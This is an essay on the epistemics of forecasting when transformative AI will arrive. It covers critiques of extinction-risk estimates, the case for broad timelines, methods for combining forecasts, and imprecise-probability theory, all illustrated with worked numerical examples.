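The medians differ by a factor of about eight, and the high end of the experts' range is at least a hundred times the low end of the superforecasters'. Few participants changed their minds. Their written reasons contained little quantitative modelling, particularly of what would happen once powerful AI existed. Narayanan and Kapoor compare these reasons to ordinary people's speculation about superintelligence.

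Members of the public were even less consistent. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, quotes a survey of 912 college graduates by the same institute. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2% when they were asked in the usual way. In a follow-up, the researchers first mentioned some very unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to give their answer as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The respondents can't have had a fixed probability in mind that they simply reported. They were not experts, though, and very small probabilities are unusually hard to think about.

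Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that no realistic track record could expose a forecaster who overstates tiny risks, which undermines the usual remedy of trusting the people with the best records. They also doubt that averaging forecasts solves the problem, because the forecasters may share a bias. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then work among others who think the same. Later forecasters may also start from the tournament's published medians. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who gives an offhand estimate of 5% in a report on some new danger. Others move their estimates towards it, and within a few years 5% is the moderate position. Keynes described something similar in financial markets. Agreement among forecasters may therefore be weak evidence that any of them is right.

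Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining argument is political. They say that in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who tips a horse for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain the pick, because listeners can ignore it. But a government that forbids companies to release their AI models openly burdens people who haven't agreed to the ban. Officials therefore have to be able to explain the reasoning behind a forecast, which they can't do if the forecaster gives only a number.

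Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that numbers communicate well here. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that word. Kent's problem was that two people could read different odds into the same phrase, and in this case they can be given the same exact number and still disagree about whether it is large.

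The essay's criticism is severe, but narrower than its reputation suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They do not object to forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise, and say that companies and other private decision-makers may find them useful. They also favour forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, provided the milestones are unambiguous, because success in predicting some milestones is evidence of a forecaster's skill with others.

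### What carries over to dates

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to forecast milestones but not extinction, and transformative AI lies somewhere between the two. It would be a milestone with few precedents, and they explicitly include the development of superintelligent AI in their complaint about precedents. The reference-class problem therefore applies to Hanna, but less severely than to forecasts of extinction, because many smaller advances that forecasters can predict and check come before transformative AI, whereas nothing comparable leads up to extinction.

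titotal's treatment of terrorism makes the difference clearer. Researchers catalogued over 13,000 attacks across 50 years and found that the number of deaths closely followed a mathematical curve. titotal extended the curve to the whole human population and got a chance of about three in a billion that terrorists would cause extinction in the next 50 years, then advised readers not to take the figure seriously. The data covered about three orders of magnitude and the extension covered another seven, so a very slight bend in the curve could make the answer a thousand times smaller. Anyone who extends a trend in AI abilities to the point of transformation also goes beyond the data. But AI abilities move towards that point over time, so a bend in the trend should show up along the way. Another decade of terrorism data would still be nowhere near extinction.

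The missing theory is just as much of a problem for dates. Comparisons with the brain's computation were made to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, so Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies directly to timelines. A defender can reply that forecasters need not rely on any one such theory and can check it against trends, surveys and past technologies. This helps if the methods fail for different reasons, but if they all assume that progress will continue as before, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

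The enormous spread of extinction estimates should carry over least to forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. A probability of extinction multiplies several uncertain quantities, such as the chance that powerful AI arrives, the chance that people then lose control of it, and the chance that nobody survives if they do. If four such quantities were each three times too high, the product would be 81 times too high. An arrival forecast involves only the first of these quantities. It may still be inaccurate, but its errors have less room to compound, unless the forecaster also derives the date from a long chain of steps.

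Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can also give a figure that is too low. In 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which comes to 1 in 64, or about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later accepted that his figure had been far too low. titotal suspects that Silver treated the stages as independent when success in one made success in the next more likely. A sceptic who lists the breakthroughs that transformative AI still needs and multiplies their probabilities could easily make the same mistake.

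Forecast dates may also be biased early, since people who expect AI soon have more reason to work on it. But in the recent evidence Todd reviewed, nearly all the forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, and the least accurate came from superforecasters and the public, not AI experts. This counts against moving every early date later to correct for bias, though these were short-range forecasts and don't rule out a bias in predictions about 2040.

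The political argument applies to any timeline that a government uses to justify a burdensome restriction. It's strongest if the forecast is the only reason for the policy and the people it burdens can't examine the reasoning. But the judge in Keynes's court case drew a distinction that seems useful here, between calculating a chance precisely and giving reasons for an estimate. The organiser could not avoid paying damages merely because nobody could calculate the woman's chance precisely, but the court owed him reasons for the figure, and it gave them by citing the 50 finalists and 12 prizes. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position when they ask forecasters to publish their process and evidence, and praise the tournament for doing so. A government could meet that standard with a rough number, as long as it gave good reasons for it.

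A harder dispute is over what governments should do when nobody can meet the standard. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help whatever the risk turns out to be, and oppose restricting AI development, which they think is likely to increase the risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know that. If forecasts are as unreliable as they say, this undermines the case against restrictions as well as the case for them, and policies that work if the risk is low should also have to work if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That may be a good rule for a democracy, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

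The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell takes the reply further. In a passage that Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) quotes and criticises, he argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, however many credible models imply that they are low. That is a strong conclusion to draw from so little, and "at least 1%" itself needs support, because ignorance doesn't show whether a probability is tiny. titotal illustrates how such minimum figures go wrong with the example of a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. He gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years because anything lower would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%, some 700 times lower.

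A neutral position is harder to find with dates. A health ministry that trains radiologists for careers lasting into the 2060s has made an assumption about AI, even if nobody there has stated a probability. So has a pension fund that expects wages to grow in 2045 much as they did in 2015. Refusing to forecast leaves those assumptions in place, and they have no better reference class to support them than Hanna's 46% does.

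### Adjusting for what the model leaves out

Richard Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, thinks many arguments about AI risk go wrong because people follow different rules for reporting a probability, a problem that isn't specific to AI. Some follow what he calls inside view norms and report what their own picture of the world implies, while others follow Knightian norms and first allow for ways that picture might be flawed or incomplete. Someone who can't imagine any plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate would put the chance of cooperation at almost 0% under inside view norms, but perhaps at 10%, 20% or 30% under Knightian norms.

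Ngo imagines one person who says the risk of an AI catastrophe is 90%, and another who replies that nobody could be so sure about something so unprecedented. The first says they have thought about it a lot and see hardly any way for humanity to survive. The second says nobody can foresee the possible ways that well, and both get annoyed. A listener who thinks any forecast in this field needs an allowance of more than 10% for unforeseen flaws will find a 90% forecast absurd whatever the reasons for it, but the speaker may not have meant to include any allowance. Ngo says this kept happening in his own debates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects catastrophe, and that they would have got further by discussing their reasons.

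He recommends that people describe their model before they make claims about the world. Listeners can examine the statement "I see very few plausible paths by which we survive" whether they would turn it into 10%, 50% or 90%. He says that anyone who wants to give a number should explain that it comes from their inside view and leaves out the allowance most people would make for that view being wrong. The advice suits timelines well. Two people who expect the same sequence of advances in AI might report an 80% and a 50% chance of arrival by 2035 only because they differ in how far they trust such expectations, and then spend an hour arguing about technology.

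Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong. Ngo agrees about the model's content, but would judge the model by the kind of support it has, such as how long the person using it has studied the subject and how many successful predictions they have made. The business people Knight described did much the same when they judged a colleague by his record.

Allowing for error in a model means giving some weight to another estimate, which need not favour later dates or lower risks. Suppose Hanna gives her curve a 70% chance of being a sound guide, and would otherwise use a cruder guess at the probability of arrival by the end of 2035. If that guess is 10%, her overall probability drops from 46% to 0.7 × 46% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 35%. If it is 50%, her overall probability rises to about 47%. Commenters on Ngo's post made the same point about catastrophe. One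 finds it hard to predict when and how anyone will develop artificial general intelligence, and is *more* pessimistic for that reason, since it seems hard to make a technology safe without being able to predict basic facts about it.

Ngo also notes that two forecasters with the same view can report different probabilities because of how they handle these allowances. The clearest report would have three parts, for example a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2035, a 30% chance that it doesn't, and 30% for everything the forecaster can't model. In practice, people add the last part to whichever side they think does not carry the burden of proof. A forecaster who thinks the burden lies on those predicting arrival will then say "40%", and one who thinks the burden lies on those denying arrival will say "70%".

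## The case for a wide spread of dates

A forecaster who accepts that the evidence is thin can still give probabilities, but spread them over many more years. Toby Ord recommends this in an essay that the research organisation Forethought published in March 2026. He thinks almost everyone should hold "broad" timelines, with probabilities spread from the next few years to many decades away. People who follow AI tend instead to join a camp with "short" or "long" timelines and argue about which is right.

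His first argument is based on disagreement among forecasters. In early 2025, Dario Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a country full of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both camps have moved towards earlier dates as evidence came in, but they still disagree. Someone with a narrow probability distribution around 2030 has to think it very unlikely that Erdil sees the matter more clearly than they do. If Erdil is as well informed and careful as they are, he will see it more clearly about half the time.

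Ord's other argument is that the experts are unsure. Epoch AI summarised the leading forecasts in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. In the same year, Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each drew a probability curve for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves overlapped a good deal. Anyone who joins a camp and adopts a narrow curve therefore claims more certainty than the camp's best-known members do.

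### Kokotajlo's curve in March 2026

Ord's main example is Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for short timelines. Kokotajlo's probability curve at the time was for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divided the curve by American presidential terms.

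| Period | Probability of arrival |
|---|---|
| Current term, ending January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, ending January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, ending January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Kokotajlo's most likely year falls in the current term, but his most likely term is the next one. This is possible because less than three years of the current term remained when Ord wrote, while the next will last four. A planner who asked Kokotajlo for the "most likely" time could have been told either term, and preparing only for that term would have meant ignoring at least about two-thirds of the probability.

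If January 2029 comes without such AI and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else in the meantime, his forecast should become 49% for the next term, 18% for the one after it and 33% for later. These figures come from dividing each remaining probability by their total, 72%. The update would have shifted probability towards distant dates, but his forecast would not have failed. AI Futures Project similarly expects that it may become less certain if the evidence starts to point to later dates, partly because the probability would then spread over more years of the tail.

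A reader who remembered only "2028" would draw a different conclusion. Ord says that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened, and he expects them to treat *AI 2027* this way. The median of four years would also mislead the reader, because almost everyone would take it to mean something like three to five. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance of a wait of more than 25.

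Ord imagines a policymaker who finally understands Kokotajlo's curve and says that Kokotajlo has no idea when AI will arrive, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord calls this a pretty good summary, though he admits that it understates how much information the curve contains. It does so badly, because the curve gave a 63% chance of arrival within two terms, by January 2033, and a policymaker who had heard only "no idea" would be unlikely to guess that the chance was so high.

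Ord's own curve is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He is also forecasting a different event, the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Some of the eight years between his median and Kokotajlo's may therefore come from the difference in threshold rather than disagreement about the evidence.

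Kokotajlo's curve has since moved much earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought his median forward by about a year and a half, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than he expected. He and his colleagues moved their dates again in November. His earlier changes were larger. AI Futures Project puts his median at roughly 2070 in 2018 (reconstructed from his 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040), 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 at the end of 2022. By January 2026 it had moved later again, to the end of 2030.

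Changes of this size are another reason for a wide spread, independent of what other people think. A coherent forecaster's current curve is the average of the curves they might hold after seeing more evidence, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone who expects next year's news to move their median five years in either direction should already put a good deal of probability on both the earlier and the later dates.

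### Combining forecasts

Readers can combine forecasts that disagree by averaging the experts' probabilities at every date. If one forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2030 and another gives 10%, the average is 35%. Ord suggests that people could do a lot worse than averaging the three curves from 2023 this way.

Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 60% is odds of 3 to 2, or 1.5, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. The square root of their product is 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 29%.

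Averaging probabilities and taking the geometric mean of odds give more different results when one forecaster is nearly certain. Forecasts of 50% and 0.1% average about 25%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 3%. A single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasters think. Averaging the probabilities makes sense if one of the two forecasters is right about AI and nobody can tell which. The geometric mean makes more sense if forecasters give extreme numbers only when they know something that justifies them.

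Both ways of averaging forecasts can go wrong when the forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each then finds independent evidence that justifies moving to 70%. Somebody who saw both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and reach 84%, but either kind of average would give 70%. Combining forecasts can therefore justify a more confident forecast than any of the individual ones.

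The choice of method matters even more for whole curves. For example, two confident forecasters might have lognormal curves like Hanna's but with half the spread, one with a median wait of 4 years and the other 25.

| Forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 2.1 years | 4 years | 7.6 years |
| Second forecaster | 13.2 years | 25 years | 47.4 years |
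| Average of their probabilities | 2.6 years | 10 years | 38.1 years |
| Average of their dates | 7.6 years | 14.5 years | 27.5 years |

Averaging the probabilities, as Ord suggests, keeps both possibilities open and gives an interval wider than either forecaster's. Averaging the dates gives an interval that begins about where the first forecaster's ends, so it leaves out almost every date that forecaster expects. But averaging the probabilities also gives an odd result, a median of ten years, when the first forecaster is 97% sure that AI will arrive sooner and the second is 97% sure that it will take longer.

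Forecasters can combine methods just as they combine different people's forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project used a weighted mixture of three methods to predict when AI could replace a company's programmers. The methods extrapolated how much AI speeds up programming, how much AI companies earn, and how long a programming task AI can complete. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. However, he had guessed the inputs to all three himself, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards the views they already held.

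### Who counts as a peer

Ord's claim that other people see more clearly half the time is true only if they are peers. If the forecaster who says 60% deserves three times as much weight as the one who says 10%, the average rises from 35% to 47.5%. The forecasts Todd reviewed give some reason to weight people unequally, because AI experts did better than superforecasters, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Someone who had assumed that anything the leaders predicted in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

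That record is short, and company leaders have a financial interest in optimism. But equal weights are a judgment about who knows what, and need a defence like any other weights. Ord's advice seems strongest for outsiders, such as a civil servant who has to read all these forecasts and can't check the reasoning behind them. A researcher who has found a specific mistake in someone else's model has much less reason to give it equal weight.

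The disagreement can also look larger than it is, because people are forecasting different things. Ord is careful to state each forecaster's threshold, but when he divides Kokotajlo's curve by presidential terms, he calls it a forecast of "transformative AI", which it wasn't. His own threshold is also loose, because the three examples he first uses to explain it could happen years apart: AI that could take over from humanity, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress.

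Ord accepts that the definition is vague and compares the situation to that of hikers climbing a mountain into a cloud. They can't say at which step they entered it, but "inside the cloud" was a useful idea when they planned the route. This is reasonable, because a sharper definition might capture the wrong thing. But part of the width of his curve may come from uncertainty about what would count, which better evidence about AI would not remove.

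In other cases the disagreement looks smaller than it is, because forecasters have already moved towards each other. For the August update, Kokotajlo estimated how quickly the extra speed that programmers get from AI was doubling. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about every three and a half months, but he used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, who thought it was slower. Averaging Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's therefore counts some of Lifland's opinion twice. Ord's two arguments are also less independent than they seem, since experts may have drawn wide curves partly because they knew that other experts disagreed.

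### Humility or unused evidence

A forecaster who has never looked at the evidence can also draw a wide curve, so width alone doesn't show careful thought. But drawing the curve too wide does tend to be a smaller error than drawing it too narrow. Suppose the evidence supports a lognormal curve with a spread of 0.5, and a forecaster reports the right median but a spread of 1. The probability she gives to the date when AI actually arrives will be too low by a geometric average of about 27%. If the evidence supports a spread of 1 and she reports 0.5, it will be about 55% too low.

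One way to tell whether a wide spread of dates reflects real uncertainty or inattention is to check whether the forecaster revises it in response to news. Over about five years, the average Metaculus forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence fell from roughly 50 years away to roughly 5. A forecaster whose spread was the same at the start and end of that period was probably ignoring relevant news, even if the spread was wide enough to seem humble.

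It also helps if the forecaster can give reasons for the width that others can dispute. In an interview published in August 2026, Ord listed fourteen mistakes that he often sees in discussions of timelines. Some are mistakes in handling uncertainty, such as quoting a single date and discarding the error bars, dismissing experts who dissent, and using the same words for very different events. Most of the others are about AI itself, such as assuming that the current benchmark is the last one AI has to master, or that computing power and money will keep growing at the same rate. These mistakes mostly make people expect AI too soon, so Ord's late median rests on claims about the technology as well as on respect for his peers. Anyone who rejects those claims has less reason to accept his long tail.

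Ord thinks people err in different directions, but that the bigger mistake is governments paying too little attention to very early arrival. Another of the fourteen mistakes is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. He compares a minister who picks whichever credible date is most convenient to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't.

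Forecasters who allow for the unknown often add probability only to later dates. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters in the August update, thought its model was too confident in giving AI a 70% chance of replacing a company's programmers by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He cut these figures to 60% and 80%, and said unknown unknowns should move the median later. But surprises can also bring dates forward. In August, even the group's most aggressive curve put the chance of AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November at less than 4%, yet in November Lifland and colleagues estimated that it had already done so.

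A wider curve would have given that surprise a higher probability, but its author would still have had to choose the number. Ord's 10% chance of arrival within three years could mean about 3% in each year, or 1% in the first year and most of the rest in the third. The probability of a very long wait is even harder to settle. A lognormal curve with Ord's median of 12 years and his 10% chance within 3 years would reach 90% at 48 years and leave only 2.5% for waits of more than a century, whereas Ord leaves 10%. He may have good reasons for the fatter tail, but disagreement among experts doesn't show whether 2.5% or 10% is right.

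## The case for a range of probabilities

A forecaster who can't defend either 2.5% or 10% could report the whole range from one to the other. Philosophers and statisticians call the theory behind such answers imprecise probability. It represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold an exact opinion. An event's lower probability is the lowest that any member gives it, and its upper probability is the highest.

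Hanna's "between 24% and 66%" came from a set like this, containing every lognormal curve with a spread of 1 and a median wait between six and eighteen years. The set also gives her a range for every other date.

| Arrival by the end of | Lower probability | Upper probability | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 7% | 34% | No |
| 2035 | 24% | 66% | Undecided |
| 2040 | 40% | 80% | Undecided |
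| 2050 | 61% | 92% | Yes |

Hanna has no single median, because the medians of her curves run from the end of 2032 to the end of 2044. She still has definite opinions. For example, every curve makes arrival in the 2030s at least ten times as likely as arrival in the 2090s.

Some people who write "30–50%" mean something weaker. They expect that more thought would lead them to an exact number, and they are guessing where it would fall, much as Karnofsky did with his "at least 10%". The philosopher Isaac Levi was more interested in people who have examined their beliefs thoroughly and still have no exact number.

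### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described choices that no exact probabilities can explain. In the best-known example, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. A player has to choose between two bets on the draw of one marble, then between two more.

| Choice | Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| One | $100 if the marble is red | Exactly 1/3 |
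| One | $100 if it is blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Two | $100 if it is blue or yellow | Exactly 2/3 |
| Two | $100 if it is red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |

Suppose a third of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they had exact probabilities and wanted to win as much as possible on average, the first choice would mean they thought red likelier than blue, and the second would mean the opposite, since yellow wins either way. No set of exact probabilities fits both choices, but a range does if people judge each bet by its worst case. Red has a 1/3 chance of winning, while the chance for blue could be as low as 0. "Blue or yellow" has a 2/3 chance, while the chance for "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3.

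Ellsberg thought this behaviour was deliberate and orderly, and that many reasonable people had no wish to change it. The pattern is common in experiments but not universal, and some researchers have found it less often than its fame suggests. Another explanation, from the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, is that people in real life suspect anyone offering an odd bet of having rigged it. A suspicious player with exact probabilities might choose just as Ellsberg described. Even if people do think in ranges, that doesn't show that they should.

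### Evidence that doesn't settle on a number

The philosopher Adam Elga rejects ranges, but he gives one of the best examples in their favour. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010), a stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability an onlooker might give to the next object being toothpaste, such as 54% or 18%, seems baseless. More computing power wouldn't help, since the onlooker hasn't failed to do some calculation.

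Levi, the statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce all conclude that people should use a range of probabilities when they have evidence like this. Levi wrote that a person might decline to give a number after a "very clear and cool judgment" that any number would be arbitrary. Walley considered lack of information the most important reason for imprecision. Joyce argued that when evidence is unspecific, people should keep every probability distribution it doesn't exclude. On his view, the fair coin gets exactly 50% and the untested bent coin gets the whole range from 0% to 100%, so the beliefs differ even before more evidence comes in.

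Defenders of exact credences often reply that somebody with no information should spread probability evenly over the possibilities. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, adapted an old puzzle to show that this advice can give conflicting probabilities. Suppose all Hanna knew was that transformative AI would take between 5 and 50 years. If she treated every length of wait as equally likely, she would give an 11% chance that it took ten years or less. But she could also describe the wait as a speed, with 5 years meaning that 20% of the distance remaining now is covered each year, and 50 years meaning 2%. If she treated every speed between 2% and 20% as equally likely, the chance of ten years or less would be 56%. Both descriptions cover the same possibilities, and her evidence gives her no reason to prefer either.

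A set containing every possible distribution avoids the conflict because it treats both descriptions alike. But it allows the chance that transformative AI arrives within ten years to be anything from 0 to 1, so it provides no information about that chance.

The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield has argued that evidence always supports an exact credence, and that it is reasonable for people to use ranges only because they lack the mental computing power to work it out. Her argument applies quite well to a forecaster who has too little time to work through the evidence, but it's harder to apply to the toothpaste example.

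### Learning with a range

People who hold a set of probability distributions update each one by Bayes' rule. Suppose their probabilities that transformative AI will arrive within five years range from 0.2 to 0.6, and researchers then publish a result that is four times as likely if AI will arrive within that time as if it won't. The update multiplies the odds in each distribution by four. At the lower end, 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4, which become 1 to 1, or a probability of 0.5. At the upper end, 0.6 is odds of 3 to 2, which become 6 to 1, or a probability of about 0.86.

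The range has moved a long way but hardly narrowed. Another independent result of the same strength would move it to between 0.80 and 0.96, and one more would move it to between 0.94 and 0.99. The upper odds remain six times the lower odds throughout, but near certainty that ratio covers only a few percentage points.

These figures assume that the result is equally strong evidence under every member of the set. If the result is twice as likely with early arrival as without it under some members, and eight times as likely under others, a range of 0.2 to 0.6 could become 0.33 to 0.92. Every probability of early arrival would rise, but the range would be wider than before. This could easily happen with AI, where people who accept the same test results often disagree about how much those results matter.

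A range from 0 to 1 never narrows in response to evidence short of proof. Suppose a result is four times as likely if AI will arrive soon as it is otherwise. A probability of *p* then becomes 4*p*/(1 + 3*p*), so 0 stays at 0 and 1 stays at 1. Every probability in between rises, but lower ones take the place of those that moved up, so no gap opens. For example, 0.1 rises to about 0.3, and 0.03 rises to about 0.1. Someone who says that nobody has any idea whether AI will arrive within five years, and means it literally, could therefore see many breakthroughs and still have the same range.

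This did not trouble Walley, who thought that complete ignorance was a trivial state of mind and that a model of it would naturally be useless in practice. Someone whose range stops just short of 0 and 1 can still learn from evidence. If Hanna started with 0.01 to 0.99 and saw five independent results like the one above, her range would shrink to between 0.91 and almost 1. The philosopher Susanna Rinard draws the stronger conclusion that nobody should ever be in a state of complete ignorance.

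Another idea is to throw out members of the set that predicted the evidence badly. Suppose the result had an 80% chance of appearing if arrival was near and a 20% chance if it wasn't. If Hanna dropped every member that gave the result less than half the probability that the best member gave it, and updated the rest, her range would go from 0–1 to 0.67–1. But she would have to choose the cut-off, and a different one would give a different range.

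So a forecaster can't use the set of all distributions, even though it solved Chandler's puzzle. Hanna has to rule out some distributions before the evidence arrives, and she needs reasons for doing so.

### Two bets and a sure $5

Elga objects that people who hold ranges can make choices that no sensible person would make. Suppose Hanna cares only about money, and money will be equally useful to her whatever happens with AI. Someone tells her that she is about to be offered two bets, one right after the other. On Bet A, she loses $10 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035 and wins $15 if it doesn't. On Bet B, she wins $15 if it arrives by then and loses $10 if it doesn't. If she takes both, she is certain to gain $5.

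A person with an exact credence will always take at least one of the bets, because Bet A is worth taking at any probability below 60% and Bet B at any probability above 40%. But on Hanna's curves, the average gain could be anything from −$1.50 to $9 for Bet A, and from −$4 to $6.50 for Bet B. Each bet seems optional when considered separately, so she might refuse both and miss the $5 guaranteed by taking both.

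She could avoid this by always betting as if the probability were 45%, the middle of her range. She would then pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if AI arrives. Elga thinks this defeats the purpose of having a range, because if the evidence can't justify a credence of exactly 45%, it can't justify a price of exactly $45 either. She could also plan to take Bet B if she refuses Bet A. Elga objects that Bet B's payoffs are the same whether or not anybody offered her Bet A. If she cares only about money, it can't be irrational to refuse Bet B after refusing Bet A but fine to refuse it otherwise.

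Elga later accepted in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) that he had overstated his case. His argument fails against one rule for choosing with a range, which is to pick the option whose lowest expected payoff across the range is highest. If Hanna follows this rule and looks ahead, she can see that she would take Bet B after taking Bet A, which guarantees her $5, but would refuse Bet B after refusing Bet A, which gains her nothing. So she takes both. Oddly, the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning something relevant.

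Other philosophers don't think refusing both bets is so damning. Sarah Moss argues in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) that our mixed intuitions about such cases are evidence for ranges, and she compares the cases to moral dilemmas. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele point out that an argument like Elga's would also prove that any two good things can be compared, which seems too strong. The dispute has reached the forums where people discuss AI risk. Grilo (2026) reposted Elga's article in July under the title *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* and said he very much agreed with it.

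The $5 doesn't depend on any probability, so Hanna doesn't need to decide how likely AI is to see that taking both bets beats refusing both. Elga's question about why Bet A should matter once it is no longer on offer is harder to answer. But it concerns how to act on a range, and answering it wouldn't determine which probability between 24% and 66% she should hold.

### News that widens a range

The philosopher Roger White devised a puzzle in which someone with a range of probabilities seems to learn something and end up knowing less. Suppose a friend knows whether some statement is true, and Hanna has no idea, so her range for it is 0 to 1. The friend writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. He paints over the heads and tails markings so she can't tell which side is which, and tosses the coin. It lands with the statement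 facing up.

Before the toss, Hanna's probability for heads was exactly 50%. Now the coin shows heads if and only if the statement is true, so her probability for heads must match her probability for the statement, and it widens to 0%–100%. It would have widened the same way if the denial had landed face up, an effect philosophers call dilation.

White thought this was absurd. Hanna doesn't seem to learn anything about heads by looking at the coin, and she knew in advance that her range would be 0 to 1 whichever side she saw. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the Reflection Principle, a rule that people's present beliefs should match what they expect to believe later. If the principle is right, she should have had a range of 0 to 1 before the toss as well, even though she knew the coin was fair. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that defenders of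 Joyce's account must either find a good reason to reject the principle or admit that rational credences in this case are exact.

Joyce replies that White looks only at the range and overlooks the set of probabilities behind it. One member of the set, for example, gives the statement a probability of 0.8. For that member, seeing the statement raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.8, and seeing the denial lowers it to 0.2. The two sides are equally likely to land face up, so the average is still 0.5, and this member satisfies the Reflection Principle, as does every other. Seeing the coin is irrelevant to heads only for someone who gives the statement a probability of exactly 0.5, and Hanna does not. The two sets she might end up with also differ, although both produce a range of 0 to 1. In one, the coin landed heads exactly when the statement is true, and in the other, exactly when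 it is false.

This seems right to me as far as it goes, and dilation seems much less strange in examples that don't involve painted coins. Suppose Hanna gives some AI milestone a probability of exactly 50%, and then a leading company abruptly stops publishing its research. The company may have made a breakthrough that it wants to hide, or it may have nothing to show. If she can't tell whether the silence is four times as likely when the milestone is close or four times as likely when it is far off, her 50% becomes a range of 20% to 80%. Many people would feel less sure of their forecast after news like that.

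However, dilation has an awkward consequence for decisions. Suppose Hanna can buy a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if White's coin shows heads. Before she looks at the coin, the ticket is worth $50 to her. After she looks, its worst-case value is zero, so she would refuse it under the rule that solved her problem with Elga's bets. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $10 to decide before looking. With exact credences, free information never makes a decision worse on average. Dilation also means a narrow range needn't reflect much evidence, since Hanna's exact 50% for heads came only from the coin's symmetry.

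### Where the range should stop

A critic can ask why Hanna's range of median waits runs from six to eighteen years rather than five to twenty. She seems to have replaced one arbitrary number with two. If she answers that the ends of the range are also uncertain, she may need a range for each end, and then a range for the ends of those. The philosopher Jon Williamson calls this the uncertainty escalator, and thinks people should stop at a single probability.

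The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's practical reply is that a forecaster should use a model of belief that is just complicated enough for the job. In the same way, someone predicting the tides has to include the moon but not Venus, while someone working out the path of a cannonball can ignore both.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who has applied imprecise probability to AI in a series of essays, distinguishes two kinds of arbitrariness. Putting a vague state of mind into exact figures always involves some arbitrary choices. Choosing one number from the middle of a range adds a second kind, because it ranks possibilities that the forecaster has no reason to rank. His example is a person who gives a probability of 0.45 to 0.65 that pausing AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and he admits that 0.42 to 0.66 or 0.5 to 0.7 might have done as well.

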